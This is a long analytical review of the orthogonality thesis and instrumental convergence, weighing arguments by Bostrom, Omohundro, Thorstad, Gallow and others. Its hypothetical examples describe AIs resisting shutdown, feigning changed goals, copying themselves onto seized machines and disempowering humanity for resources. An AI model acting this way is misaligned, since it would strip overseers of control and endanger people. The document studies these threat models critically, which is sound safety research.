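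One precaution is to ask someone who rejects a claim to search for countermodels. For example, a person who fears AI may be better at finding gaps in the argument that a superintelligence would hack its own reward and stop, while an optimist may be better at finding gaps in the argument that it would seek power.

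## The claim that any intelligence can have any goal

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. It appears in most arguments that advanced AI is dangerous, because if intelligence brought good values with it, people could trust a superintelligence to behave well. Bostrom stated the thesis in 2012: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." Orthogonal axes are at right angles, like those of a graph, where a point's position along one axis doesn't limit its position along the other.

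Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He avoids "rationality" because some philosophers use it for something more demanding. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain normally, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom replies that the man could still be a superb planner, which is all the thesis requires.

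Bostrom allows for some exceptions. A very weak mind may not have enough memory to represent a complicated goal. It may also lack the processing power to use the goal in its decisions, which may be necessary for the goal to count as its own. A thermostat, for example, could not value justice. Armstrong also excludes unfeasibly complex goals, and accepts in *General purpose intelligence* that the thesis is false if "taken literally". These exceptions give little reason to expect a superintelligence to be safer, since it would have plenty of memory and a harmful goal need not be complicated.

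### Three versions of the thesis

People use the name "orthogonality" for at least three different claims.

| Version | What it claims | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | For almost any goal, a highly intelligent agent with that goal could exist | A large class of goals that no highly intelligent agent could have |
| Equal difficulty | Such an agent needs no special complications or defects, whatever its goal | Goals that an agent could keep only by being less capable or more contorted |
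| Independence | Among the AIs people build, intelligence and goals are uncorrelated | A tendency for more capable AIs to have particular goals |

Bostrom argues for the possibility version. Arbital also defends equal difficulty, which it calls the "strong form" of the thesis, except that some goals are hard for anyone to achieve. Neither version implies independence, which is a forecast about real machines. Suppose 99 of the first 100 superintelligences valued human welfare and the other valued only paperclips. The paperclip machine would show that such a mind is possible, but most of the superintelligences would still be benevolent.

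*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a forum post, argues that people defend the possibility version and then draw conclusions that need independence. When its author polled readers on what the thesis implies about intelligence and goals, 14 of 16 answered that the two have no relationship or an extremely weak one. In a reworded poll, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is theoretically possible, though an early comment may have influenced them. The polls are too small to show how common the confusion is, but it also occurs in print. The post quotes a paper by David Denkenberger and colleagues that cites Bostrom for the claim that an AI's goals are "essentially arbitrary", although Bostrom had argued only that almost any goal is possible.

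Even if intelligence and goals were independent, that would not show that AI is likely to be dangerous. Among chess programs, strength is independent of goal because they all have the same goal, from the feeble to the superhuman. An argument that a superintelligence will probably have an inhuman goal also needs a premise about which goals are common. Often the premise is that human-friendly goals are a tiny fraction of all goals and that building an AI resembles picking one at random. But the fraction depends on how the goals are weighted, and developers do not pick goals at random.

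Some arguments about risk require a much weaker claim than that any intelligence can have any goal. For example, the warning that developers should not rely on intelligence to make an AI kind requires only that they could build a capable AI that is unkind.

### The case for possibility

Bostrom draws support from the philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs alone cannot motivate anyone to act. Someone who believes it is raining will take an umbrella only if they also want to stay dry. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every fact, including facts about what people call good, without acquiring a new final goal.

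Many philosophers reject Hume's view, so Bostrom gives three ways in which the thesis could be true without it. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override any that its moral beliefs produced. It might be extremely intelligent but never form the beliefs that motivate. Or its mind might be so alien that it contained nothing like human beliefs and desires. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that Bostrom only says one could believe these things. That is a fair criticism of using them to forecast what AIs will want. It is a weaker objection to a claim about what is possible, since any one of the three would be enough if it is coherent.

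Arbital offers a more direct argument. Suppose aliens promised a million dollars for every paperclip people made. People could work out how to make a great many without special difficulty. They would study metallurgy, build factories and eat to stay alive. Planning this means answering factual questions about how many paperclips each action would lead to, and the answers do not depend on why anyone wants to know. An agent that valued paperclips for their own sake could therefore do the same planning.

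This argument tacitly assumes that one can replace the reason for making paperclips without damaging the planner. That would be false if, for example, an agent could keep valuing paperclips only by failing to notice how pointless they are. Arbital answers that noticing would make no difference. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he would foresee the murders and he opposes murder. A paperclip maximiser would likewise refuse to become kind, because it would foresee fewer paperclips. The comparison is persuasive when the agent already has a definite goal and understands it.

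Armstrong starts from AIXI, a mathematical description of an agent with unlimited computing power that collects reward as well as any agent can, whatever earns the reward. Since AIXI could never exist, he imagines it designing the best real-world agent for some goal G. This does not quite show that an intelligent agent could have goal G, because if none could, the best real-world agent for G would be stupid. Arbital also notes that AIXI-tl, a version limited to finite computing power, can have goals only about its own inputs, such as a reward signal, and not directly about things in the world.

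His better argument works from what someone who denies the thesis has to believe. If no efficient agent with goal G can exist, then neither training nor evolution on any planet could produce one. A human society that badly wanted to build one would fail even with a million years and huge resources. The society could not even pursue G efficiently itself, which is hard to accept, because people will competently do almost anything if they are paid or threatened.

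A critic can reply that paid or threatened people have G only as an instrumental goal. Armstrong responds by combining the threat and the threatened agent in one system. The agent is a human-level AI that wants to survive, and a simple module measures progress towards G and punishes the AI whenever progress is poor. For a superintelligent version, he imagines an oracle, an AI that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. A human-level AI with goal G could ask the oracle which action would best achieve G and then do it. Anyone who denies that a superintelligence could have goal G must explain why nobody could build this combination of oracle and human-level AI.

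Both designs depend on a broad sense of "goal", because no single part of the machine has to both value G for its own sake and understand how to achieve it. The oracle design also assumes that the oracle has no goals of its own that distort its answers. But people affected by such a machine would care mainly about what it did, and if we define goals by what a machine does, the possibility version of the claim is well supported.

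### Would a superintelligence discover morality?

Great ability does not guarantee good values, even in humans. Armstrong lists brilliant people who supported the Nazis, including the physicist Philipp Lenard and the mathematician Oswald Teichmüller. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's remark that very few great scientists of the 20th century did so. This suggests at most a correlation between intelligence and good values among people, who share a biology and often an education. Dung takes seriously the argument that a superintelligence might learn more about right and wrong, since intelligent people learn most things faster than others, but he rejects the conclusion that it must have good goals.

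A stronger objection comes from moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, points out that two more premises are needed to conclude that a superintelligence would be moral. Any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn the moral truth, and any such agent that learns it must be motivated to act on it. Philosophers dispute all three premises. If someone gave realism a 50% chance, and each of the other two a 50% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be 12.5%.

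For this objection to work, its premise about motivation, called moral internalism, has to be unusually strong. Arbital suggests that modern internalists mostly hold a milder view, that a person who sincerely calls an action right is thereby motivated to do it. That view wouldn't apply to a machine that never made moral judgements of its own. Such a machine might predict perfectly what people would call right but choose its actions only by the number of paperclips they produce. Dung also argues that the objection misunderstands what internalism implies. Bostrom adds that a superb planner might lack a faculty needed to fully understand morality.

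These replies do not refute the realist. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser could not see that preserving ecosystems was a better goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that a machine that switched for this reason could not have been a pure paperclip maximiser. He later conceded that this answer was somewhat circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable goal of that kind, which the realist denies. But the realist is making a claim about every highly capable mind, and has offered little evidence for a claim that broad.

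Objective morality would not necessarily protect people either. Häggström recalls Bostrom's example of a superintelligence that discovers that only pleasure has value. It would have reason to turn all available matter, including human bodies, into whatever produced the most pleasure per kilogram.

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues for a moral superintelligence without assuming moral realism. He says that even "maximise paperclips" is far too vague to program. It leaves open whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that nobody could ever use because the machine had used up all the paper and people. Since no programmer could settle every such question in advance, the machine would have to learn its final goal.

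Learning normally requires a standard of success. If the machine used a deeper goal to correct its final goal, the deeper goal would have been the final one all along. Petersen proposes that the standard is coherence, meaning how well all the machine's beliefs and possible goals fit together. A coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves, and he thinks Parfit's man doesn't. If the man books a painful operation for Tuesday, he knows that on Tuesday he will try to cancel it, so he must plot against his future self.

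Petersen then argues that there is no sharp line between a future self and a descendant for software that can copy and rewrite itself. The machine would see itself as one stage in a chain of agents that pass on a purpose, starting with its human designers. To work out its own goal, it would consider why they wanted paperclips. Their purposes are not sharply separate from other people's, so it would end up reconciling everyone's goals, which Petersen regards as more or less what ethical reasoning is.

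The weakest step is from understanding the designers' goals to sharing them. A woman may know exactly why her parents wanted her to be a doctor and still coherently choose to become a painter. Petersen himself mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who aims to maximise suffering. He also concedes that his argument might not apply at all to a goal simple enough to specify exactly, such as making as many copies as possible of one precisely described piece of metal. He put the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. That seems high for an argument with so many steps, but even if it is right, it doesn't refute the possibility version.

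### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, set out the standard argument for disaster as two premises and a conclusion:

1. People may well build a superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

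They accept both premises but say that "intelligence" means something different in each. The premise about losing control refers to a greater degree of the general intelligence humans have, while the orthogonality thesis refers to instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goal one is given. General intelligence includes the ability to reconsider goals. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both to enjoy themselves, and let the child win.

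Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. The existing program is harmless partly because it considers nothing beyond the board. To be a threat, the new version would need thoughts such as "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off". Müller and Cannon ask why a machine capable of this thought could not also think "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". If it could, they see no reason to assume that it would keep its original goal.

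Häggström replies that being able to consider a claim is different from concluding that it is true. A superintelligence could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, and it would reject the idea because it is intelligent. A machine whose only goal is to win at Go could also consider whether something else is more important, but it would judge importance by the number of games won and conclude that nothing is.

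Müller and Cannon are right that the argument for disaster must show that a general intelligence, and not only a narrow game-playing program, can have any goal. But their own conclusion needs the extra premise that a mind able to reconsider its goals would change them in a way that kept people safe. Human experience gives this only weak support. People do revise their goals, but they usually have several that conflict, and they are often unsure what they want. A machine with one precise goal would have much less to revise. A network trained on human writing might have goals as muddled as those of the people who wrote it, and Häggström says little in his reply about where reflection would lead such a network.

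### Agents that change their goals

An AI with a clear goal could still have a reason to abandon it. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) includes a story in which programmers discover that their paperclip maximiser has made itself about as intelligent as a person, and they consider turning it off. If the AI promised to look after their interests, they would expect it to break the promise once the danger had passed, and they would probably catch it if it only pretended to have changed its goal. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and the programmers' wishes.

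Suppose an AI whose goal is to make paperclips would make 1,000 if its programmers left it running with that goal, but it thinks there is only a 10% chance that they will. Keeping the goal gives it an expected 100 paperclips. If rewriting the goal guarantees its survival and it then makes 400, rewriting is the better choice by the old goal. Miller and colleagues identify three conditions that usually have to hold for an AI to make such a change. The AI must expect the change to produce a better result by its current utility function, it must care how others treat it, and they must be able to see at least part of that function.

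Changes like this can add up to a result the original AI would have hated. In another of their examples, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance and agree to value both products equally. The allies then meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its values. Under their shared utility function, the extra thumbtacks from cooperation outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The former paperclip maximiser now wants to rid the universe of paperclips, although it made each change willingly.

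Miller and colleagues conclude that orthogonality is false in its strong form, that almost any pairing of intelligence and goal is stable in every environment, but still holds in a weaker form, that almost any pairing is stable in some environment. Arbital uses similar labels for a different distinction. An AI far more powerful than anything around it can keep its goal because it has nobody to placate, and this case worries people most. Miller and colleagues say that nothing in their paper weakens the arguments about risk. The paper does suggest that people might be able to bargain with an AI while they can still inspect its goals and switch it off.

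Taylor (2024) argues in *The Obliqueness Thesis* that greater intelligence changes an agent's values without leading all agents to the same ones. One reason is that agents express their goals in terms of how they understand the world, and learning changes that understanding. If a machine valued paperclips and then learned physics that replaced its everyday idea of an object, it would have to decide what counted as a paperclip. A goal such as calculating digits of pi seems less affected by this problem, though the machine would still need to decide which physical events counted as calculating.

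Another reason is that more intelligent agents would tend to get rid of circular preferences, like those in Geraschenko's objection to the argument from the space of minds. An agent with such preferences may pay a small fee for each swap and end up with what it started with, minus the fees. Some patterns of preference therefore do not fit well with high intelligence, but this does not rule out a consistent desire for paperclips.

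Taylor also argues that behaviour does not determine where beliefs end and values begin. Suppose a walker thinks there is a 20% chance of rain. Taking an umbrella has a utility of 6 if it rains and 4 if it doesn't, while leaving it at home has utilities of 0 and 5. The expected utilities are

with umbrella: 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.4

without: 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 5 = 4

A second walker thinks the chance of rain is 50%, but cares less about what happens in the rain (her utilities are 0.4 times the first walker's) and more about what happens when it is dry (1.6 times his). The totals are again 4.4 and 4, and the two will always make the same choice. Intelligence clearly affects beliefs, so Taylor infers that it probably affects values too. This does not necessarily follow, because an engineer might specify beliefs and values separately even if an observer could not tell them apart. Taylor considers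 this argument weaker than the one from consistency.

These arguments count against independence and give some reason to doubt equal difficulty, since some goals may take extra work to keep as an agent learns. But they offer little reassurance, and Taylor denies that a superintelligence would have to be morally good. In a comment on the essay, Wei Dai noted that if superintelligences can end up with different values, and people could accept only some of them, it matters as much as ever which values they get.

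According to Arbital, the researcher Paul Christiano thought it possible that only some goals can stay stable in a powerful AI that reflects on itself, and that human-friendly goals might not be among them. This was not his leading hypothesis. If it were true, the thesis would be false, and a safe superintelligence would be harder to build, perhaps impossible.

### Evolved minds and language models

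*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that separating intelligence from values is unrealistic. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved because they helped organisms survive, and what an animal learns depends on what it needs. This explains well why no known animal has intelligence without values, but it does not show that intelligence requires any particular values. Engineers also do not have to repeat evolution. A language model can learn a lot of chemistry by predicting text, without needing food.

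Language models learn more about human values as they become more capable, because their capabilities and their knowledge of values come from the same writing. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) compared the models' judgements with the decisions of machines in science fiction. The models mostly agreed with people and disagreed with the fictional machines. The paper concludes that the results appear to challenge orthogonality, because approaching general intelligence "naturally yields common sense" and makes the paperclip disaster unlikely.

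This is evidence against an old worry that a brilliant machine would wreck the world because it misunderstood an instruction. It cannot refute the possibility version, which allows for any number of well-behaved models. It is also weak evidence that ability itself produces good values, because developers train commercial models to give answers people approve of and could use the same methods to reward the opposite answers. A fair test would compare models of different ability that had received the same training in values, or none.

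*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a similar point about experiments in which an AI learns the wrong goal, such as a game-playing agent that collects keys instead of using them to open chests. The paper points out that any current language model can explain why such a goal is mistaken, and that many of the experiments used very simple systems. It is right that these examples fall far short of showing that a superintelligence would pursue a catastrophic goal. But explaining why a goal is mistaken is an intellectual skill, and the orthogonality thesis allows a machine to have that skill and still pursue the goal.

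There are other reasons to expect a correlation between ability and acceptable goals. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* suggests that human-compatible AI may be about as easy to build as any other kind, and nearly all developers would prefer it. The easiest route to general intelligence might also be to copy human minds, including their motives. However, Bostrom's paper argues that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to create than one with human-like values. He was thinking of goals that someone writes into a program. Current language models learn human concepts from text long before anyone tries to give them a goal, which makes the advantage of simple goals much less certain.

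### The version that passes

With its missing conditions added, the thesis is that great skill at prediction and planning does not by itself guarantee any particular final goal. This holds provided that the agent can represent the goal, the goal is coherent and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence, and nobody gives the agent a reason to change it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) similarly states that training a very capable AI does not guarantee that it will value human welfare or be averse to power. A convinced moral realist can still reject the thesis, but only by defending all three premises that Häggström lists.

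Arbital draws two practical conclusions, that people could build a kind AI and that an AI that turned out unkind would not automatically correct itself. The first matters as much as the second, because it means the thesis alone is not a reason for despair. Orthogonality allows a superintelligence devoted to human welfare, although it doesn't provide a method for building one. Armstrong thinks the thesis is useful to designers mainly as a warning to work carefully on an AI's goals, because high intelligence will not supply good ones.

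The thesis does not establish how likely developers are to give an AI the wrong goal. That depends on how training shapes goals, which no argument about possible minds can settle. The thesis also does not show that an AI with the wrong goal would do harm. A superintelligence that wanted only to count the grains of sand on one beach might count them and stop, unless it had some reason to take control of things that people need.

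## The informal argument that different goals lead to the same means

Omohundro and Bostrom each gave a reason why a machine with a harmless goal might take things that people need. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) imagines a robot whose only goal is to win games of chess, and compares it to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". The robot can't win games while it is off, so it will try to stop its owners from unplugging it. More computers would let it play more games, so it will break into other machines and copy itself onto them. Being smarter would help it win later games, so it will look for ways around any barrier to changing its own program. It will also protect its goal, because it would win fewer games if it stopped caring about chess.

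Little of this depends on chess. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro restates the argument, starting from the fact that most goals require physical and computational resources and that more resources usually allow a better result. Bostrom lists five instrumental goals: survival, unchanged final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He avoids Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People file tax returns to avoid trouble, not because they feel an urge to file them, and an AI could likewise protect itself without valuing its survival for its own sake.

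Bostrom qualifies most of the list. Software can copy itself, so an AI might accept being shut down if a copy with the same goals carried on. Greater intelligence isn't always worth the resources it takes either. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. But Bostrom thinks a superintelligence without serious rivals would have reason to acquire unlimited resources, whichever of an extremely wide range of goals it had. If it wanted only to calculate digits of pi, it would destroy people as soon as it expected to get more digits by doing so.

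### From useful to catastrophic

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad points out that Bostrom's thesis combines two claims, and that an argument for catastrophe needs a stronger claim than either. A comparison with money shows how much these claims differ.

| Thorstad's name | Claim about AI | Similar claim about money |
|---|---|---|
| Goal Realization | Power would help to achieve a wide range of final goals | Money would help most people to get what they want |
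| Goal Pursuit | A wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue power | Most people will try to earn money |
| Catastrophic Goal Pursuit | A wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity | Most people will try to take over the world to get more money |

Nearly everyone finds money useful and tries to earn some, but hardly anyone tries to take over the world. Thorstad has many uses for more money, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

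In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow gives another reason why people do not pursue everything that would be useful to them. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because the attempt would take too much time and would probably fail.

Goal Realization can also be trivially true, because power is useful by definition if "power" means the ability to achieve one's ends without giving anything up. Gallow remarks that birthday candles would be useful in the same sense if having them meant giving nothing up, yet nobody expects AIs to seek out birthday candles. Seeking this kind of power also need not leave anyone else worse off. For example, an AI that wanted to save whales would try to put itself in a better position to save them.

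To get from usefulness to catastrophe, the argument therefore needs further premises about how AIs choose, what they want and what their alternatives cost.

### Must a capable AI maximise expected utility?

Arguments that an AI will pursue whatever is useful to it usually treat the AI as an expected utility maximiser. The standard reason for expecting this is the money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable to an agent but together leave it worse off. An agent with circular preferences is vulnerable because it may pay for each swap and end up with the item it started with. Omohundro expects a self-improving AI to search itself for every such weakness, including ones that nobody has exploited yet, and to remove those it can fix without using too many resources. He says that in the limit it will behave like an expected utility maximiser.

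The mathematics behind this goes back to von Neumann, who proved with Oskar Morgenstern that an agent's choices fit expected utility exactly when its preferences meet four conditions:

- **Completeness:** given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble that might give A to the same gamble with B in A's place.
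- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, the agent will risk getting C for a high enough chance of A, but not for a very low one.

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an introduction to the subject, refers to a very large family of "coherence theorems" that support Omohundro's conclusion. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, examined the theorems people cite and found none that proves an agent must either maximise expected utility or be open to exploitation. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't mention exploitation, so using it to make a prediction about AI requires a separate money-pump argument for each of the theorem's conditions.

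Thornley thinks the argument for completeness fails. Suppose a collector has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent between them, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer the egg and the dollar to the album. If she still has no preference, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. A trader could then offer her the album for the egg and the dollar, and afterwards offer her the egg alone for the album. If she accepted both trades, she would end up with the same egg and one dollar less. She can avoid this by never choosing an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. Under this rule she keeps the album, which goes against none of her preferences. An agent with preferential gaps can therefore avoid the money pump without becoming an expected utility maximiser.

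A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* objected that one could equally deny that there are impossibility theorems about voting, since people can doubt Arrow's assumptions too. Thornley answered that he had used earlier writers' definition of a coherence theorem. This is a good answer, because Arrow's conclusion follows from his stated conditions, while the claim about exploitation does not follow from the conditions of the theorems people cite for it.

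Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, instead finds a gap at continuity, because nobody has produced a money pump against agents that violate it. The closest case is an agent that would pay a penny to avoid any chance of some outcome, however small, which may be unwise but doesn't guarantee a loss.

Bales also doubts that avoiding every money pump would be worth the trouble. A trader can use a money pump only if they know the agent's preferences and control the right goods, and fraud and threats work even on agents with consistent preferences. Company boards survive in highly competitive markets even though their majority votes can be circular. For example, if Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, then a board made up of these three prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X.

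The remaining, weaker claim is that the risk of exploitation pushes AIs closer to maximising expected utility, especially in situations they often meet. Grace (2021) defends a claim of this kind in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. This may be enough for Omohundro's argument, because an agent with a few preferential gaps can still want more of something and find resources useful for getting it.

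Even the full premise would predict very little by itself because, as Bales notes, any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a vacuum cleaner that always moves right maximises a function that gives a point for each move to the right. The argument depends much more on what an AI wants.

### Goals that are never finished

Bostrom's argument that an agent has a reason to survive begins with an agent whose final goal "extends some way into the future". Gallow describes an AI whose only goal is to bring its owner a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. It has no use for advanced technology or a large stock of resources, because acquiring them would only delay the milk. This AI is a counterexample to the claim that every goal gives an AI a reason to seek great power.

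An AI with a short task can still have a reason to resist shutdown. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that early shutdown sets back any goal that takes some time to achieve. The milk robot has a reason to stay on until it delivers the milk, but that will be soon, and fighting its owner would probably make the milk late.

Bostrom replies that a goal can be more open-ended than it looks. Suppose an AI wants to make exactly 32 paperclips, gets a utility of 1 if it succeeds, and is 99% sure that it has. Counting them again might raise its confidence to 99.9%, which adds 0.009 to its expected utility. Another count might raise its confidence to 99.99%, which adds 0.0009. The gains shrink but never reach zero, so an AI with nothing better to do would keep checking and keep acquiring resources for more checks.

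Bostrom says this holds only if using the extra resources doesn't reduce anything the AI cares about. If each check lowered its utility by 0.001, the AI would make the first and skip the second. Designers who want a bounded task to stay bounded should therefore make effort or side effects lower the AI's utility too, or build an AI that stops when it is sure enough, which a strict expected utility maximiser would not do.

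Two other restrictions on an AI's goals might not stop it from expanding into space. An AI that cared only about its home planet could still use distant resources to build defences around it. An AI that cared less and less about the future might still keep expanding, because it would discount the future downsides of expansion at the same rate as the future benefits. Both examples assume that space travel takes few resources and that the AI has no rivals.

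### Values that rule out the means

Thorstad's reluctance to rob banks comes from his other values, and an AI may have other values too. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) applies this point to survival, arguing that agents have sets of goals, so staying on may help with one goal but not with the whole set. An AI that wanted both to finish a report and to obey its users would have a reason to stay on and a reason to let them switch it off.

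*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that a mind obsessed with one goal would be stuck in a small niche, and that having many values is part of what makes intelligence adaptable. This may well be true, but it offers people little protection, because an AI could have many values without any of them concerning human welfare.

Defenders of the argument reply that developers may fail to give an AI the right scruples. Thorstad quotes an example from Stuart Russell, in which people ask a superintelligence to cure cancer as quickly as possible and it gives everyone on Earth tumours to test more drugs. Thorstad accepts that AIs will probably have somewhat wrong values, but says that wrong values need not be catastrophic, as with an AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea. To be catastrophic, he says, an AI would have to give far too little weight to human disempowerment,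 or value something else enough to outweigh it.

The danger of swamping depends on whether the value the AI places on its other goals has a limit. Suppose an AI counts disempowering humanity as a loss of 1,000 and each new mathematical proof as a gain of 1. It would refuse to disempower humanity for 500 extra proofs but would do it for a million. If the total value it places on proofs has no limit, enough proofs will outweigh any fixed penalty.

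A strict prohibition, which no gain could outweigh, would solve that problem. It would also violate continuity, since the AI would accept no gamble that included any chance of the forbidden result. By Bales's account, nobody has shown that such an agent is vulnerable to a money pump, so the case for expected utility does not rule it out. In practice, almost every action carries some tiny risk of disaster, and an AI that refused all such risks might do nothing useful. A workable prohibition would have to apply to what the AI itself deliberately does, and designers would still need a way to make the AI obey it.

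### Keeping the same goal

A dangerous goal does lasting harm only if the AI keeps it. Omohundro and Bostrom expect the AI to keep it, for much the same reason that Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people. Both allow exceptions. For example, an agent might give itself a desire for revenge, and show it to others, to deter attacks.

In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), the philosophers Southan, Ward and Semler challenge the ordinary case as well. They argue that when an agent abandons a goal, it does not thereby fail to take the means required for any goal it has. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She spends the first day painting and doesn't press it, so she is working towards her goal that day. On the second day she stops painting, but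 by then she no longer has the goal, so there seems to be no time at which she fails by her own standards.

Marian's story is one of the philosophers' own examples, slightly simplified by a critic in a forum discussion of the paper. The critic thinks Marian makes her mistake when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall at that moment and chooses something that will prevent it. Another commenter distinguished two kinds of agent. One judges the whole future by the goals it has now, and so protects them. The other judges each future moment by the goals it will have then, so it has no reason to protect its present goals and would readily switch to ones that are very easy to satisfy.

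An expected utility maximiser with a fixed ranking of outcomes judges the future by its present goals, so the timing objection fails for it, apart from the exceptions that Omohundro and Bostrom list. The objection does succeed against the broader claim that any agent with a goal must protect it or be irrational. Southan accepted in the discussion that people might well build AIs that protect their goals, but he said this would be a fact about those AIs, whereas instrumental convergence is supposed to hold even for minds unlike any that people know.

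### Taking or trading

Omohundro's chess robot steals because nothing in its goal counts against theft. But theft can be a bad plan even for a thief without scruples, since victims fight back and later refuse to trade. Suppose an AI could either buy 60 computers or try to seize 100 and get none if it fails. If it values each computer equally, seizing is better only if its chance of success is above 60%.

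Bostrom accepts that expansion may not be worthwhile for an AI that has rivals of similar power or lacks the technology to expand without using many resources. He is most confident that it would be worthwhile for a superintelligence with neither problem. The more powerful an AI is relative to everyone else, the more likely it is to succeed in seizing what it wants, and the less it needs what people can offer in exchange. He also warns against relying on an AI that behaves well only because cooperation benefits it, since its behaviour could change once cooperation no longer did.

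Gallow objects that a cost is something an agent does not want, so the claim that costs fall as intelligence rises assumes something about the agent's desires. An AI that loved calculating pi, for example, might dislike every hour spent on conquest. He is right about such costs, but the chance that a seizure fails depends on the AI's ability, whatever it wants. The premise that taking costs less than trading is therefore plausible for one AI far ahead of all others, but much less so for one among many that can detect and punish theft.

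### What random desires favour

These premises about goals would be unnecessary if almost any goal led to the same means. Gallow tests this with an imaginary superintelligence called Sia, who maximises expected utility. She assigns a number to every way the world might turn out, according to how much she desires it. Gallow draws these numbers independently at random, without favouring any outcome.

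He proves that for any two options Sia might face, random desires are just as likely to favour one as the other. The odds are therefore even if her only choice is whether to gather resources. Three biases appear when she has more options or makes several decisions in sequence.

One bias is towards options that leave less to chance. Suppose one option has a certain outcome and two others could each lead to any of four equally likely outcomes. If the values of the outcomes are drawn at random from a bell curve, the certain option is best about 40% of the time and each of the others about 30%. The value of an uncertain option is an average over its possible outcomes, so it is rarely very high or very low.

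An agent with random desires is also more likely to keep them than to change them. Suppose Sia can either keep her present desires and then choose between prizes *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will make her choose *a*. She can end up with her old desires and *a*, her old desires and *b*, or new desires and *a*. Each result is equally likely to be the one she likes best, so there is a two in three chance that her favourite involves keeping her desires.

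She is also likely to prefer choices that lead to further choices. If she sees five prizes one at a time and can take only one, her favourite has a four-in-five chance of coming after the first, so she will probably wait.

Gallow finds that random desires give Sia, his imagined AI, no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence. Becoming smarter may even leave more to chance, because she cannot foresee what her smarter self will decide. In one example, Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Random desires make her more likely to play, because playing can lead to further choices. Gallow warns that "more likely" does not mean "likely". People asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they will probably choose neither.

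These results are a good answer to anyone who thinks the variety of possible goals is enough to prove that different goals lead to the same means. They are less informative about the goals an AI might actually have. In Gallow's model, how much Sia values a world with 100 paperclips gives no clue to how much she values one with 101. Resources are most useful for goals where more is better, and his random draw almost never produces such goals. In the online discussion *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow agreed that his way of spreading probability over desires was the right thing to object to, and asked his critics for a better one.

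His result about pairs of options is also easy to misread. With the five prizes, every plan is equally likely to be the best, but four of the five plans begin with waiting. Similarly, most of the best plans could begin with gathering resources if doing so opened up enough further plans. Whether it does depends on the situation, and Alexander Turner and others have proved theorems meant to identify when it does.

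### What training might add

Thorstad concludes from Gallow's work and his own that nobody can predict dangerous power-seeking without substantive assumptions about the AIs in question. Defenders of the argument can accept this and look for those assumptions in how companies train AI. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* predicts that people will build increasingly agent-like systems, which could be worth a lot of money. An AI that ran a shipping business for a year would need to stick to an objective, build up reserves, recover from interruptions and avoid being cheated. Bales describes how developers create pressure toward such systems by keeping and improving the most competent ones and dropping the rest. Training for long, hard tasks could therefore select for consistent choices, distant goals and persistence, which are the properties that Omohundro and Bostrom assume.

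This is the defenders' best reply, and it does not depend on random goals or on a theorem about coherence. But training can also select for restraint. Developers can reward an AI for staying within a budget, obeying the law and stopping when told to, and can penalise it for cheating its suppliers. Such training might produce an AI with real scruples or one that breaks the rules only when it expects nobody to notice. The outcome depends on the details of training, so we need evidence from trained systems to determine it.

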